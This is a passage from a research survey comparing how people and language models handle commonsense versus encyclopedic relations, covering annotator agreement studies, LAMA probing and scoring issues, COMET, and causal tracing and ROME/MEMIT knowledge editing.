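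Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 random triples from each of several resources. Three workers rated each triple as always or often true, sometimes or likely true, farfetched or never true, or invalid, and they could also decline to judge. A triple counted as acceptable if a majority gave it one of the first two ratings. The workers accepted 91.3% of the triples from ATOMIC 2020, 88.5% from the original ATOMIC, and 88.6% from a commonsense subset of ConceptNet. They accepted only 41.7% from TransOMCS, a collection that software had extracted from web text, so they were not simply agreeing with everything.

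People appear to agree much more about commonsense statements than about relation labels, but the acceptance rates could miss a good deal of disagreement. If one worker thinks that exercise always causes sweat and another thinks that it sometimes does, both count as accepting the triple. A triple accepted by two of three workers also counts the same as one accepted by all three.

The wording of the question also matters. ObjectUse did significantly worse than ConceptNet's UsedFor, probably because ObjectUse includes unusual uses that a rater could reasonably find farfetched, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat.

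For a similar rating task, *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 among three workers, with the labels reduced to accepted or not. Two workers with that kappa would agree on about 70% of triples if half of the triples were acceptable, and on about 89% if nine in ten were. A kappa of 0.41 is therefore compatible with an acceptance rate near 90%, and neither number alone is enough to judge how far the workers agree.

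### How much common sense people share

Common sense is supposed to be something that people know they share, so an acceptable statement may still not be common sense. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, therefore asked participants whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. Each of the 2,046 participants rated 50 of the 4,407 statements, so each statement received about 23 ratings.

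The statements came from seven sources, including ConceptNet (581 statements) and ATOMIC (697). The other five were news stories, campaign emails, aphorisms, and two sets that people wrote for the purpose.

For a statement $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of people who agree with it, and let $a_i$, its awareness, be the share who correctly predict the majority's view. Whiting and Watts combine them as

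$$c_i = 2\left|p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|, \qquad m_i = \sqrt{a_i c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is consensus and $m_i$ is what they call commonsensicality. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "experience is imperative to run a country", which gives a consensus of 0.73. Since 21 of the 22 expected most people to agree, awareness is 0.95 and the combined score is 0.83. A statement that everybody rejects can also score 1, because people can share the knowledge that something is false.

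Scores varied widely. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, reports that plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest and that differences in race or political leaning had little effect.

Whiting and Watts also measured how much whole groups agree. Their "pq common sense" is the largest fraction $p$ of people who give the same responses to at least a fraction $q$ of the statements. In the reading-group slides *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu (2024) puts $p$ at about 8% when $q$ is a quarter and close to zero when $q$ is a half.

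Those figures are less alarming than they sound. They come from 50 statements chosen to range from obvious to divisive, and nobody rated all 50, so a statistical model predicted most of the answers. People are also much less likely to agree on a whole set of statements than on one. If 86% of people gave the usual answer to each of 13 statements, and their answers were independent, only about 14% would give the usual answer to all 13. So the result gives little reason to think that people disagree about what a hammer is for. It does suggest that any two people's lists of obvious truths will probably differ once the lists are long enough.

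The approach has since spread to benchmark design. Annotators for *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) judged, for each answer option, whether they believed the label and whether it was common knowledge. But they saw the proposed label first, which may have made agreement more likely.

### The same statements put to language models

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models the same two questions and scored them against the human majority. Twenty-five scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of participants. Most of the models are now a few generations old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

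The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 beat a third of participants, the 13-billion version almost none, and the 70-billion version 7%. Common sense seems unlikely to vary with model size in this way, so the test may partly measure how a model handles yes-or-no questions.

Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They then calculated a commonsensicality score for each statement and compared it with the human score. The highest correlation was 0.43. Scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign of how much people differ.

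The second number, the correlation of 0.60, depends partly on the sample size. Each half contains only about 12 ratings per statement, so chance differences in who rated what would keep the correlation below 1 even if the two halves had the same mix of opinions. Adding raters would raise it even if nobody changed their mind.

This study also comes closest to comparing encyclopedic and commonsense statements using the same people and questions. Participants had sorted the statements into facts, such as that the Pope leads the Catholic Church, and opinions. On a 100-point scale, facts scored 9.4 points higher on average. The difference is clear but modest, and the split between facts and opinions doesn't match the one between Wikidata and ConceptNet, because "a ball is round" is both a fact and a ConceptNet entry.

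### Cultural variation

The finding that demographics matter little applies to a narrow group. According to Nguyen and colleagues' supplement, all but ten of the people recruited for these ratings lived in the United States, so the ratings could not have revealed differences between countries.

GeoMLAMA (Yin and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models know about those differences, for example that brides usually wear white at American weddings and red at Chinese ones. The dataset has 3,125 prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili about everyday life in the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya. Yin and colleagues tested 11 multilingual models and found that they were not inherently biased toward knowledge about the United States, and that a country's own language was not always the best one for eliciting knowledge about that country. A researcher who tests a model only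 in English, or only in the local language, may therefore underestimate what it knows.

BLEnD (Myung and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to 16 countries and regions and 13 languages. Models did better on questions about cultures with a large online presence. Even for GPT-4, the best model in the study, scores on short-answer questions differed by up to 57 percentage points between cultures.

"Brides wear white" is a generic statement with no clear scope. "Brides in China traditionally wear red" is also generic, but naming the country gives it more or less one answer, which somebody could check against surveys or a reference book. Some apparent disagreement about commonsense relations may just come from missing qualifiers. Wikidata's statements can include qualifiers, but a ConceptNet triple has no place for them.

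Dates would also help. One ConceptNet statement that participants rated was that the first thing you do when you surf the web is turn on your computer. This was presumably obvious to the volunteer who wrote it, but many people now use a phone.

### When contributors' views become data

Contributors can agree on a false statement, and statements about groups of people are the clearest case. Mehrabi and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured how favourably ConceptNet describes groups defined by origin, religion, gender and profession. They found severe biases and large disparities between groups in all four categories, as well as biases in two models that used ConceptNet as a source of common sense. Filtering out the biased triples reduced the biases but made the models perform worse.

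Hwang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they imported part of ConceptNet into ATOMIC 2020. They put three relations (CapableOf, HasProperty and MotivatedByGoal) through an extra round of crowdsourcing to remove triples that were invalid or described people in a prejudiced way. Stereotypes fit easily into HasProperty, because "lawyers are dishonest" has the same form as "lemons are sour".

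The problem is worse for generics than for facts about individuals. Somebody can ask for evidence that a named lawyer is dishonest, but an honest lawyer does not refute the general claim that lawyers are dishonest. A majority vote may not filter it out either, if most of the voters share the stereotype. Hernandez and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by separating bias relations, such as the gender people associate with an occupation, from commonsense ones.

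A model that completes "lawyers are" with "dishonest" has learned something about what people say. Whether that counts as knowledge depends on whether the relation is meant to describe lawyers or opinions about lawyers, and HasProperty does not distinguish the two.

### Errors and disputes in Wikidata

Encyclopedic data have errors too. In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) looked for low-quality statements among those that editors had removed and nobody had restored, those that editors had marked as deprecated, and those that broke a constraint. They found duplicate entities, missing triples, subjects or objects of the wrong type, and confusion over taxonomy.

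Choosing a relation can be difficult in Wikidata as well, as the taxonomic errors show. Wikidata separates "instance of" (Lassie is an instance of dog) from "subclass of" (bulldog is a subclass of dog), and contributors mix them up. For many concepts, the choice isn't obvious even to a careful person. These two relations are much more like ConceptNet's IsA than like place of birth.

None of the three indicators measures the error rate. Editors may remove a true statement because it is badly sourced or redundant, and a false birthplace that names a real town doesn't violate any constraint. Reports of violations can also be badly inflated, as they were for male populations.

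Some disputes in Wikidata are disagreements rather than errors. A better map would not settle which country Crimea belongs to, but editors who disagree about it usually know what the dispute is about and can record each claim with its source. Most wrong birthplaces could be corrected from a document that exists somewhere. For commonsense relations, it is hard to say what document would settle whether a path is natural or whether PersonX is deferential.

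The studies above don't establish how large the difference is, because none of them had the same annotators judge Wikidata and ConceptNet triples under the same instructions. That experiment would be fairly easy to run. The results would need to include raw agreement as well as kappa, since most triples in both databases are probably acceptable.

### Noise or real variation

One traditional view is that annotator disagreement is noise. There is a right answer, each annotator has some chance of missing it, and the errors cancel out if enough people vote. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. On this view, a researcher who needs one gold label should screen out careless workers, collect more votes, and perhaps ask an expert to settle the hard cases. Much of the work described above follows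 some version of this approach.

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that much disagreement among annotators is not error, and that researchers should keep it in their data and use it when they train and evaluate models. Sap and colleagues take a similar position on ATOMIC, treating its annotations as a distribution over likely inferences.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) offer evidence for this view in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They collected 50 ratings for each of about 500 pairs of sentences, asking how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair should gather around one value, but for about a fifth of the pairs, two clusters fitted the ratings better than one. Disagreement persisted when they collected more ratings and when they gave raters more context.

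Majority voting works badly when opinion is closely split. In the ratings that Nguyen and colleagues used, 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up". If 57% of the population agrees, a panel of three will return "agree" only about 60% of the time, so the gold label depends heavily on who is on the panel. A larger panel would make the label more stable, but it would still mark 43% of people as wrong.

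Neither view is likely to be right about every commonsense relation. When one annotator labels a sentence IsA and another labels it HasProperty, there may be a rule they could learn to apply consistently, but there is no such rule for people who disagree because they picture different weddings.

A researcher who suspects that people really do disagree but still needs one label has three options, each with a drawback. They can accept any answer that a reasonable share of people give, which makes the test easier to pass. They can name the population, so that the label means "what most American crowdworkers said", which is accurate but narrower than "common sense". Or they can keep only the statements that nearly everybody agrees on.

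The last option is probably the most convenient for work on a model's internals, because measurements are simpler when each prompt has one clear answer. But it changes what the researcher is studying, since the filtered set will contain more literal, factual statements about the physical world, which people agree about most, and fewer about motives, feelings and social life. If a model then processes the filtered set much as it processes facts about birthplaces, the filter may be part of the reason.

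## Asking models to complete factual and commonsense triples

Researchers can test a language model on triples without looking inside it. They put the subject and relation into words, leave out the object, and read what the model produces. These tests provided the first comparison of encyclopedic and commonsense relations in language models. The comparison depends heavily on scoring, because a commonsense prompt often has several good answers and the data may list only one.

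### Precision at one on LAMA

This line of work starts with LAMA, which Petroni and colleagues assembled from T-REx, ConceptNet, Google-RE and SQuAD. Google-RE is a set of birthplaces, birth dates and places of death taken by hand from Wikipedia. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset, from which they rewrote 305 questions as statements with a blank, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by". Every answer is a single token, and every model chooses from the same vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens.

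The main score is precision at one, the share of prompts for which the model ranks the expected object first. Petroni and colleagues calculate it for each relation and then average the scores across relations. The table shows the results for BERT-large, the best model overall, next to a baseline that always predicts the relation's most common object.

| Source | Prompts | Most common object | BERT-large |
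|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, place of birth | 2,937 | 4.6% | 16.1% |
| Google-RE, date of birth | 1,825 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Google-RE, place of death | 765 | 6.8% | 14.0% |
| T-REx, one-to-one (2 relations) | 937 | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| T-REx, many-to-one (23 relations) | 20,006 | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| T-REx, many-to-many (16 relations) | 13,096 | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| T-REx, all 41 relations | 34,039 | 22.0% | 32.3% |
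| ConceptNet, 16 relations | 11,458 | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| SQuAD | 305 | not given | 17.4% |

In a one-to-one relation, such as "capital of", each subject has its own object. In a many-to-one relation, such as "place of birth", each subject has one object, but many subjects can share it. In a many-to-many relation, a subject can have several objects.

BERT-large scored 13 points lower on ConceptNet than on T-REx, but the other results in the table make it doubtful that the model knew less common sense than encyclopedic facts. Most ConceptNet relations allow several objects, so the closest comparison is with T-REx's many-to-many relations, where the gap is only five points. Guessing also works much better on T-REx. BERT-large beat the guessing baseline by ten points on T-REx as a whole, by two points on its many-to-many relations, and by 14 points on ConceptNet. Subtracting the baseline therefore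 puts ConceptNet ahead, although neither the raw score nor this difference is a proper measure of knowledge.

Encyclopedic relations can be hard even when they are functional. BERT-large did worse on birthplaces than on ConceptNet, and it almost never got a birth date right. Petroni and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves commonsense knowledge "at a similar level to factual knowledge".

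### Sensible answers that count as errors

Petroni and colleagues print one randomly chosen prompt for each of ten ConceptNet relations. BERT-large's top answer matches the expected one only once, when it completes "Ravens can" with "fly". But most of the nine errors are reasonable. The model predicted that birds have "wings" (the expected answer was "feathers"), that typing requires "patience" ("speed"), that time is "short" ("finite"), and that you would celebrate because you are "happy" ("alive"). Only its prediction that a joke would make you want to "cry" seems clearly odd.

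The T-REx examples include a few cases like this. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, BERT-large gave "Labour" when the data had "Labor". It also named India as a country with which Kenya has diplomatic relations, while the expected answer was Uganda. More of the errors are real, though, such as naming IBM as the developer of Oracle's JDK.

*Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) makes the same criticism of LAMA, pointing out that "birds have" could end with "legs" or "eyes". This can lower scores a lot. If every prompt had five equally good answers and the data listed only one, a model that knew all five and ranked them in random order would score 20%, about what BERT-large got on ConceptNet.

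### Surface-form competition

Different wordings of the same answer can also compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test that crowdworkers wrote with the help of ConceptNet. The question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. That leaves little for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can be the most likely option.

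To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide the probability of each answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a neutral prompt from the same kind of task:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For CommonsenseQA, the neutral prompt $x_{\text{domain}}$ is "? the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability after both the question and the neutral prompt, so its rarity largely cancels out, and the score reflects how much the question raises the answer's probability.

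This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7% for the largest GPT-3 model, and from 33.2% to 44.7% for a version with 2.7 billion parameters. The models didn't change, so the original scores must have understated what they could do.

A further experiment supports the explanation that different wordings compete for probability. Given a prompt about why a bar closed, GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to "it was crowded" than to "it was 3 AM". Holtzman and colleagues then reversed the prompt and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each reason. Wordings could not compete because the string being scored was always the same, and the correct reason, "it was 3 AM", scored highest. In the original direction, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log probability from about −16 to −20, or roughly 55 times less likely if these are natural logarithms. In the reversed direction,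 the log probability was about −12 for both times.

The correction does not always help. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it lowered the largest model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, averaging the log probability over an answer's tokens gave 77.2%, while the correction gave 53.5%. The scoring method can therefore change the same model's commonsense score by more than 20 points.

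*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition cannot change a prediction if the total probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and at most 0.2 is left for other strings, so competition cannot change the prediction. If they have 0.03 and 0.02, the gap is only 0.01, and the unlisted strings could hold enough probability to change it. LAMA's ConceptNet prompts are even more exposed to competition because they list no options, so the expected word must be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary.

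### Scoring against a set of answers

Holtzman and colleagues' correction deals with rare wordings, but it cannot add "wings" to a list that contains only "feathers". Researchers need to collect more answers to do that. Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) did this in *ProtoQA*, using the format of the American game show Family Feud. They asked 100 people in the United States each of 154 questions, such as what people usually do before they leave the house for work, and experts grouped the answers by meaning. For that question, 43 people mentioned showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast.

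A model gives a ranked list of answers, and each answer earns the size of the group it matches. The score for the first $k$ answers is

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{\text{total size of the groups matched}}{\text{total size of the } k \text{ largest groups}}$$

where each group counts only once. A model that answers "shower" and then "eggs" gets 73 of 73 points. One that answers "shower" and then "wash" gets 43 of 73, because both answers belong to the same group. The score therefore doesn't punish a model for choosing one good answer over another of similar popularity, and it rewards knowing several.

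Scores also depend on how answers are matched to groups. With exact matching, GPT-2's top answers earned 5.6% of the available points. When Boratko and colleagues used RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, to match answers with similar meanings, the same answers earned 38.7%. The human comparison, which pooled the replies of 30 new people per question, rose only from 78.4% to 81.2%. Exact matching found fewer than half of the matches that human judges accepted, while about a quarter of the matches RoBERTa made were wrong. Boratko and colleagues recommend a method of intermediate strictness, which accepts synonyms from WordNet and gave GPT-2 6.2%.

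They also found that only 24.3% of the answer groups had a counterpart in ConceptNet, even with loose keyword matching. The questions didn't come from ConceptNet, so there was no particular reason to expect it to cover them, but the figure suggests that an answer key taken from ConceptNet leaves out a lot of what people commonly say.

Some of the models' errors did reflect missing knowledge. GPT-2 failed to name light bulbs as something people often replace around the house, even after training on Family Feud questions. Boratko and colleagues blame reporting bias, people's tendency not to write down what everyone already knows. A model's training text may name a capital city thousands of times but hardly ever mention that light bulbs need replacing.

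Both effects probably contribute to LAMA's 13-point gap. The scoring problems look large enough to explain all of it, but none of these studies rescored LAMA's ConceptNet prompts against a full set of acceptable answers, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Negated prompts and distracting words

Scores can be too high as well as too low, if a model gets the right answer without using the whole prompt. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's prompts. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly".

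The model's top answer stayed the same after negation for 31% of the ConceptNet prompts, 45% of T-REx's many-to-one prompts and 54% of its many-to-many prompts. The model therefore ignored negation for factual relations as well as commonsense ones. A model that answers "Moscow" both for where Anatoly Alexine was born and for where he was not born has at best learned an association between the two names.

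Kassner and Schütze then put a misleading word in front of prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can", the model answered "talk" instead of "fly". Here the two kinds of relation did differ, with more errors on commonsense relations than on encyclopedic ones. When the misleading word was chosen at random from the data, BERT-large got 52% of its previously correct ConceptNet answers wrong, but only 13% to 27% of those on T-REx, depending on the type of relation. When the word was a more tempting wrong answer, it got 83% wrong on ConceptNet and 30% to 60% on T-REx.

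This might mean that BERT-large's commonsense answers were less robust. But the ConceptNet test had only 146 prompts, and a distracting word can more easily change the answer when a prompt has several reasonable endings. Kassner and Schütze removed distracting words that were correct answers, but even their own example, "talk", is not a clear error, because parrots can talk.

### Near-copies of training triples

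Another way to test commonsense knowledge is to train a system on part of ConceptNet and ask it about the rest. The test is only informative if the remaining triples are new. Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, examined a widely used test set of the triples with the highest confidence in ConceptNet. They compared each test triple with its closest neighbours among the 100,000 training triples. About 87% were minor rewordings of training triples, sometimes under a different relation. For example, (egg, IsA, food) was in the test set and (egg, IsA, type of food) was in the training set.

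In a random sample of ConceptNet, 31% of the entries were rewordings. The high-confidence test set probably had a higher share, because statements that many people contribute tend to be in the database in several wordings.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested small neural networks, not large language models, on judging whether a triple is true. The best one had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.95 on the third of the test triples closest to the training data, and 0.72 on the third furthest from it. Another model checked only whether the subject and the object each suited the relation, without comparing them with each other. It scored 0.91 on the closest third and 0.57 on the furthest. A system can therefore do well on triples close to its training data just by learning what kinds of phrases a relation connects.

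### Models that write triples

In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) moved from checking triples to generating them. They trained GPT, an early OpenAI language model, further on ATOMIC or ConceptNet triples so that it would write an object when given a subject and a relation. Crowdworkers then judged whether the results were plausible. This avoids relying on a single expected answer, since "wings" and "feathers" can both be accepted.

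*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* used GPT-3 to write a collection of triples from scratch. The researchers showed GPT-3 a few examples of each of seven ATOMIC relations, and it produced 6.5 million triples. They then had people judge 10,000 of these and used the judgments to train a second model, the critic, to filter out triples that people would reject.

| Study | Triples | Accepted by people |
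|---|---|---|
| Bosselut and colleagues | ATOMIC, human-written | 86.2% |
| Bosselut and colleagues | ATOMIC, COMET's top answer | 77.5% |
| Bosselut and colleagues | ConceptNet, COMET's top answer | 91.7% |
| *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* | ATOMIC 2020, human-written | 86.8% |
| *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* | GPT-3, unfiltered | 78.5% |
| *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* | GPT-3, strictest filter (2.5 million triples) | 96.4% |

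COMET's score of 91.7% on ConceptNet may overstate its ability, because the test used the high-confidence triples that Jastrzębski and colleagues had criticized. Bosselut and colleagues report that 59% of the ConceptNet triples COMET generated were absent from its training data, but some of these were simplified copies of training triples. For example, COMET generated that a doctor can "save life", where the training data had "save person life".

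Other examples are harder to explain as copying. In the training triples, mangoes appeared only as something used for salsa, yet COMET wrote that a mango is a fruit. A version without GPT's earlier training on ordinary text wrote that a mango is a spice. The knowledge that mangoes are fruit therefore probably came from that earlier training, and the model learned how to express it from the ConceptNet triples.

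COMET's results on ATOMIC also varied by relation. Raters accepted 92% of its top answers about how PersonX feels, close to the 95% for human-written ones. For what happens to PersonX, they accepted 53% of its answers, compared with 84% of human-written ones. Feelings may be easier partly because a few safe answers, such as "happy," fit many events and earn the same credit as more specific ones. GPT-3's collection has over a million triples about how PersonX feels but only about 2,000 different answers, while the much smaller human-written set has about 12,000.

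"Symbolic Knowledge Distillation" raises the concern that the critic would keep only safe triples from the GPT-3 collection, but finds that the share of distinct triples, measured by word overlap, rose from 68% to 80% under the strictest filter. The paper also tests a version of GPT-2 trained on the filtered triples. People accepted 87.5% of its answers about new events, compared with 73.3% for GPT-3 and 81.5% for a similar model trained on human-written triples. The much smaller model beat the one that had written its training data, which suggests that GPT-3's lower score reflected both how much knowledge it had and how well the prompt drew that knowledge out.

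### Work from 2025 and 2026

BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are several generations old, so their scores don't indicate how many commonsense triples a current system would complete correctly. These scores are still useful for showing how scoring affects the comparison.

Recent work often treats language models as a source of commonsense data. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracts a graph of cultural common sense from them. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) uses models to write new turns for 200 partial dialogues, guided by up to 12 ATOMIC relations, and evaluates the results automatically. Automatic evaluation reduces human work, but an evaluating model trained on similar text may share the generating model's mistaken associations.

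*CommonWhy* (2026) is a dataset for testing causal commonsense reasoning about named entities. LAMA kept named entities and commonsense relations apart, and questions that combine them could help distinguish the effect of a named subject from the effect of a commonsense relation.

Some new evidence also suggests that training can affect performance on factual and commonsense tests differently. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) describes research models trained to predict concepts, so that different wordings of one idea no longer count as unrelated targets. These models did better than ordinary ones on three tests of scientific and factual reasoning, but no better on three commonsense tests, including HellaSwag. If competing wordings were the main obstacle to commonsense performance, one might have expected the reverse. The result is inconclusive, however, because the two groups of tests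 also differ in format and HellaSwag scores are very sensitive to the scoring method.

### Several routes to the same answer

Even a perfect scoring method would not show how a model arrives at its answers, because the same word gets the same score however the model reaches it. When BERT-large completes "Ravens can" with "fly", it may have learned something about ravens in particular. It may instead connect ravens with birds, and birds with flying. Or it may tend to put "fly" after "can" whenever the subject is an animal with wings.

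Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on encyclopedic prompts from T-REx when the object appeared more often in its training text, while the frequency of the subject made no such difference. The model may have learned more facts about common objects, or it may just have favoured common words. Negated and misleading prompts can rule out some explanations, since a model that ignores "not" is evidently not using the whole sentence. But they cannot show where in the network the answer comes from. Two models could give identical answers to every prompt in LAMA even if one stored each fact in a few MLP weights and the other spread it across many layers.

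## The single-answer assumption in causal tracing and knowledge editing

Causal tracing can, in principle, tell two such models apart. Meng and colleagues used it to find which hidden states matter most when GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) recalls a fact. They then tested the result with ROME, which edits the model's weights to change a fact. Both methods work with one object per prompt. That is reasonable for "The Space Needle is in downtown", but much less so for "A knife is used for", which has several correct completions.

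### Three runs of the same prompt

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researcher saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, so the model loses much of its information about which building the prompt concerns. The restored run uses the same noisy input, but the researcher replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

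If $o$ is the expected object, here "Seattle", the two main measurements are

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring one hidden state raises that probability again. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where restoration helps most.

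Across 1,000 statements, the right object's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the layer 15 output at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the gap between the two runs. States near the end of the network at the prompt's last token also had large effects, as expected, since the model's answer is computed from there.

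Meng and colleagues also restored the MLP and attention contributions separately. Restoring a single layer made almost no difference, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. This is the main evidence for placing factual recall in the middle MLP layers.

The pattern doesn't hold for every fact. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the state at "Mitsubishi" mattered but the one at "Electric" did not. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the model seems to have relied mostly on the word "Madame", which looks more like guessing from a French title than recalling a fact about her.

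The method already assumes a single object when researchers choose the examples. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue prompts from CounterFact and kept a text only if the correct object appeared before any other capitalized word. They then used everything before the object as the prompt. When the answers are cities, the capitalization rule removes texts in which another city appears first. It wouldn't remove texts in which another use of a knife appears first, because uses such as "slicing" aren't capitalized.

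The measurements rely on the same assumption, since both effects measure changes in the probability of one object. If restoring a state makes the model give a different correct answer, the indirect effect doesn't reflect the improvement.

### An invented example with a knife

Suppose a researcher traces the prompt "A knife is used for" and gets the following probabilities. The numbers are invented, and the four answers stand for every answer people would accept.

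| Answer | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Total effect | Indirect effect | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cutting | .35 | .10 | .15 | .25 | .05 | 20% |
| slicing | .20 | .05 | .30 | .15 | .25 | 167% |
| chopping | .15 | .05 | .20 | .10 | .15 | 150% |
| spreading | .10 | .05 | .10 | .05 | .05 | 100% |
| All four | .80 | .25 | .75 | .55 | .50 | 91% |

If the database lists only "cutting", the restored state recovers .05 of the .25 probability that the noise removed. Measured over the whole set of correct uses, it recovers .50 of .55, and the restored model gives a correct use three times out of four, almost as often as in the clean run. A researcher who measured only "cutting" would probably conclude that this state has little to do with the model's knowledge of knives.

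Tracking the set has its own problems. Somebody has to write the list of answers, and an incomplete list brings back part of the original error. The sum also doesn't show that the restored model now gives "slicing" a higher probability than "cutting", which might matter to a researcher. And restoring a state that carried only the general idea of a kitchen tool might raise the probabilities of all four answers along with those of "stirring" and "peeling". It would therefore be sensible to report the result for each answer as well as for the set, and to check that wrong answers don't become more probable too.

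### How ROME and MEMIT write a new object

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a store that links keys to values. The key is a vector that represents the subject, and the value is a vector that the rest of the model can turn into facts about that subject. ROME takes three steps to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

First, it finds the key, $k_*$, by running the model on several short texts that end with "Space Needle" and averaging the vectors inside the MLP at the last token of the name.

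Second, it searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris". It tries out different outputs $z$ for the MLP at that token and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt, and each $x_j$ is a short random text placed before it. The second term is a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.

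Third, ROME changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys the model produces on a sample of Wikipedia. Of all the matrices that map $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, $\hat{W}$ disturbs the existing links between keys and values the least.

The edit objective also assumes one object. The term $-\log P(o^*)$ reaches zero only when the new object has all the probability. Meng and colleagues stop the search early if $\mathcal{L}$ falls to 0.05. Since the penalty can't be negative, "Paris" must then have a probability of at least about 95%. That leaves at most about 5% for all other answers, which is fine for the location of a tower. But teaching a model that knives can also open letters would push "opening" to the same 95%, and "cutting" would have to share the remaining 5% with every other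 use. The third step would work just as well with a value that spread probability over several objects, if the objective rewarded such a value.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended ROME to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT still raises the probability of a single new object for each fact, but it spreads the changes over several layers. As *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) sets out, the update to each layer is

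$$\Delta = (M - WK)\,K^T (C + KK^T)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the new keys and those of $M$ are the values that should go with them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main mathematical difference. ROME forces the new key to give exactly the new value, while MEMIT looks for the best overall fit by least squares.

Both methods edit in one direction only. Teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple doesn't teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook. The MEMIT paper also reports that some relations are harder than others to edit without affecting other subjects.

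### How CounterFact scores an edit

One CounterFact record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The dataset scores this edit in three ways:

- **Efficacy** asks whether "Glasgow" is now more probable than "Ankara" after the prompt that the edit used.
- **Paraphrase** asks the same after two rewordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".
- **Neighbourhood** asks whether "Ankara" is still more probable than "Glasgow" for other organizations that really are in Ankara, such as the television channel TRT Haber.

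Each score is the share of comparisons that come out as intended, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the three. These are the results for GPT-2 XL over 7,500 records:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning, which trains the layer further on the new fact, changed the edited facts but also corrupted many neighbouring ones. ROME left the neighbouring facts almost unchanged.

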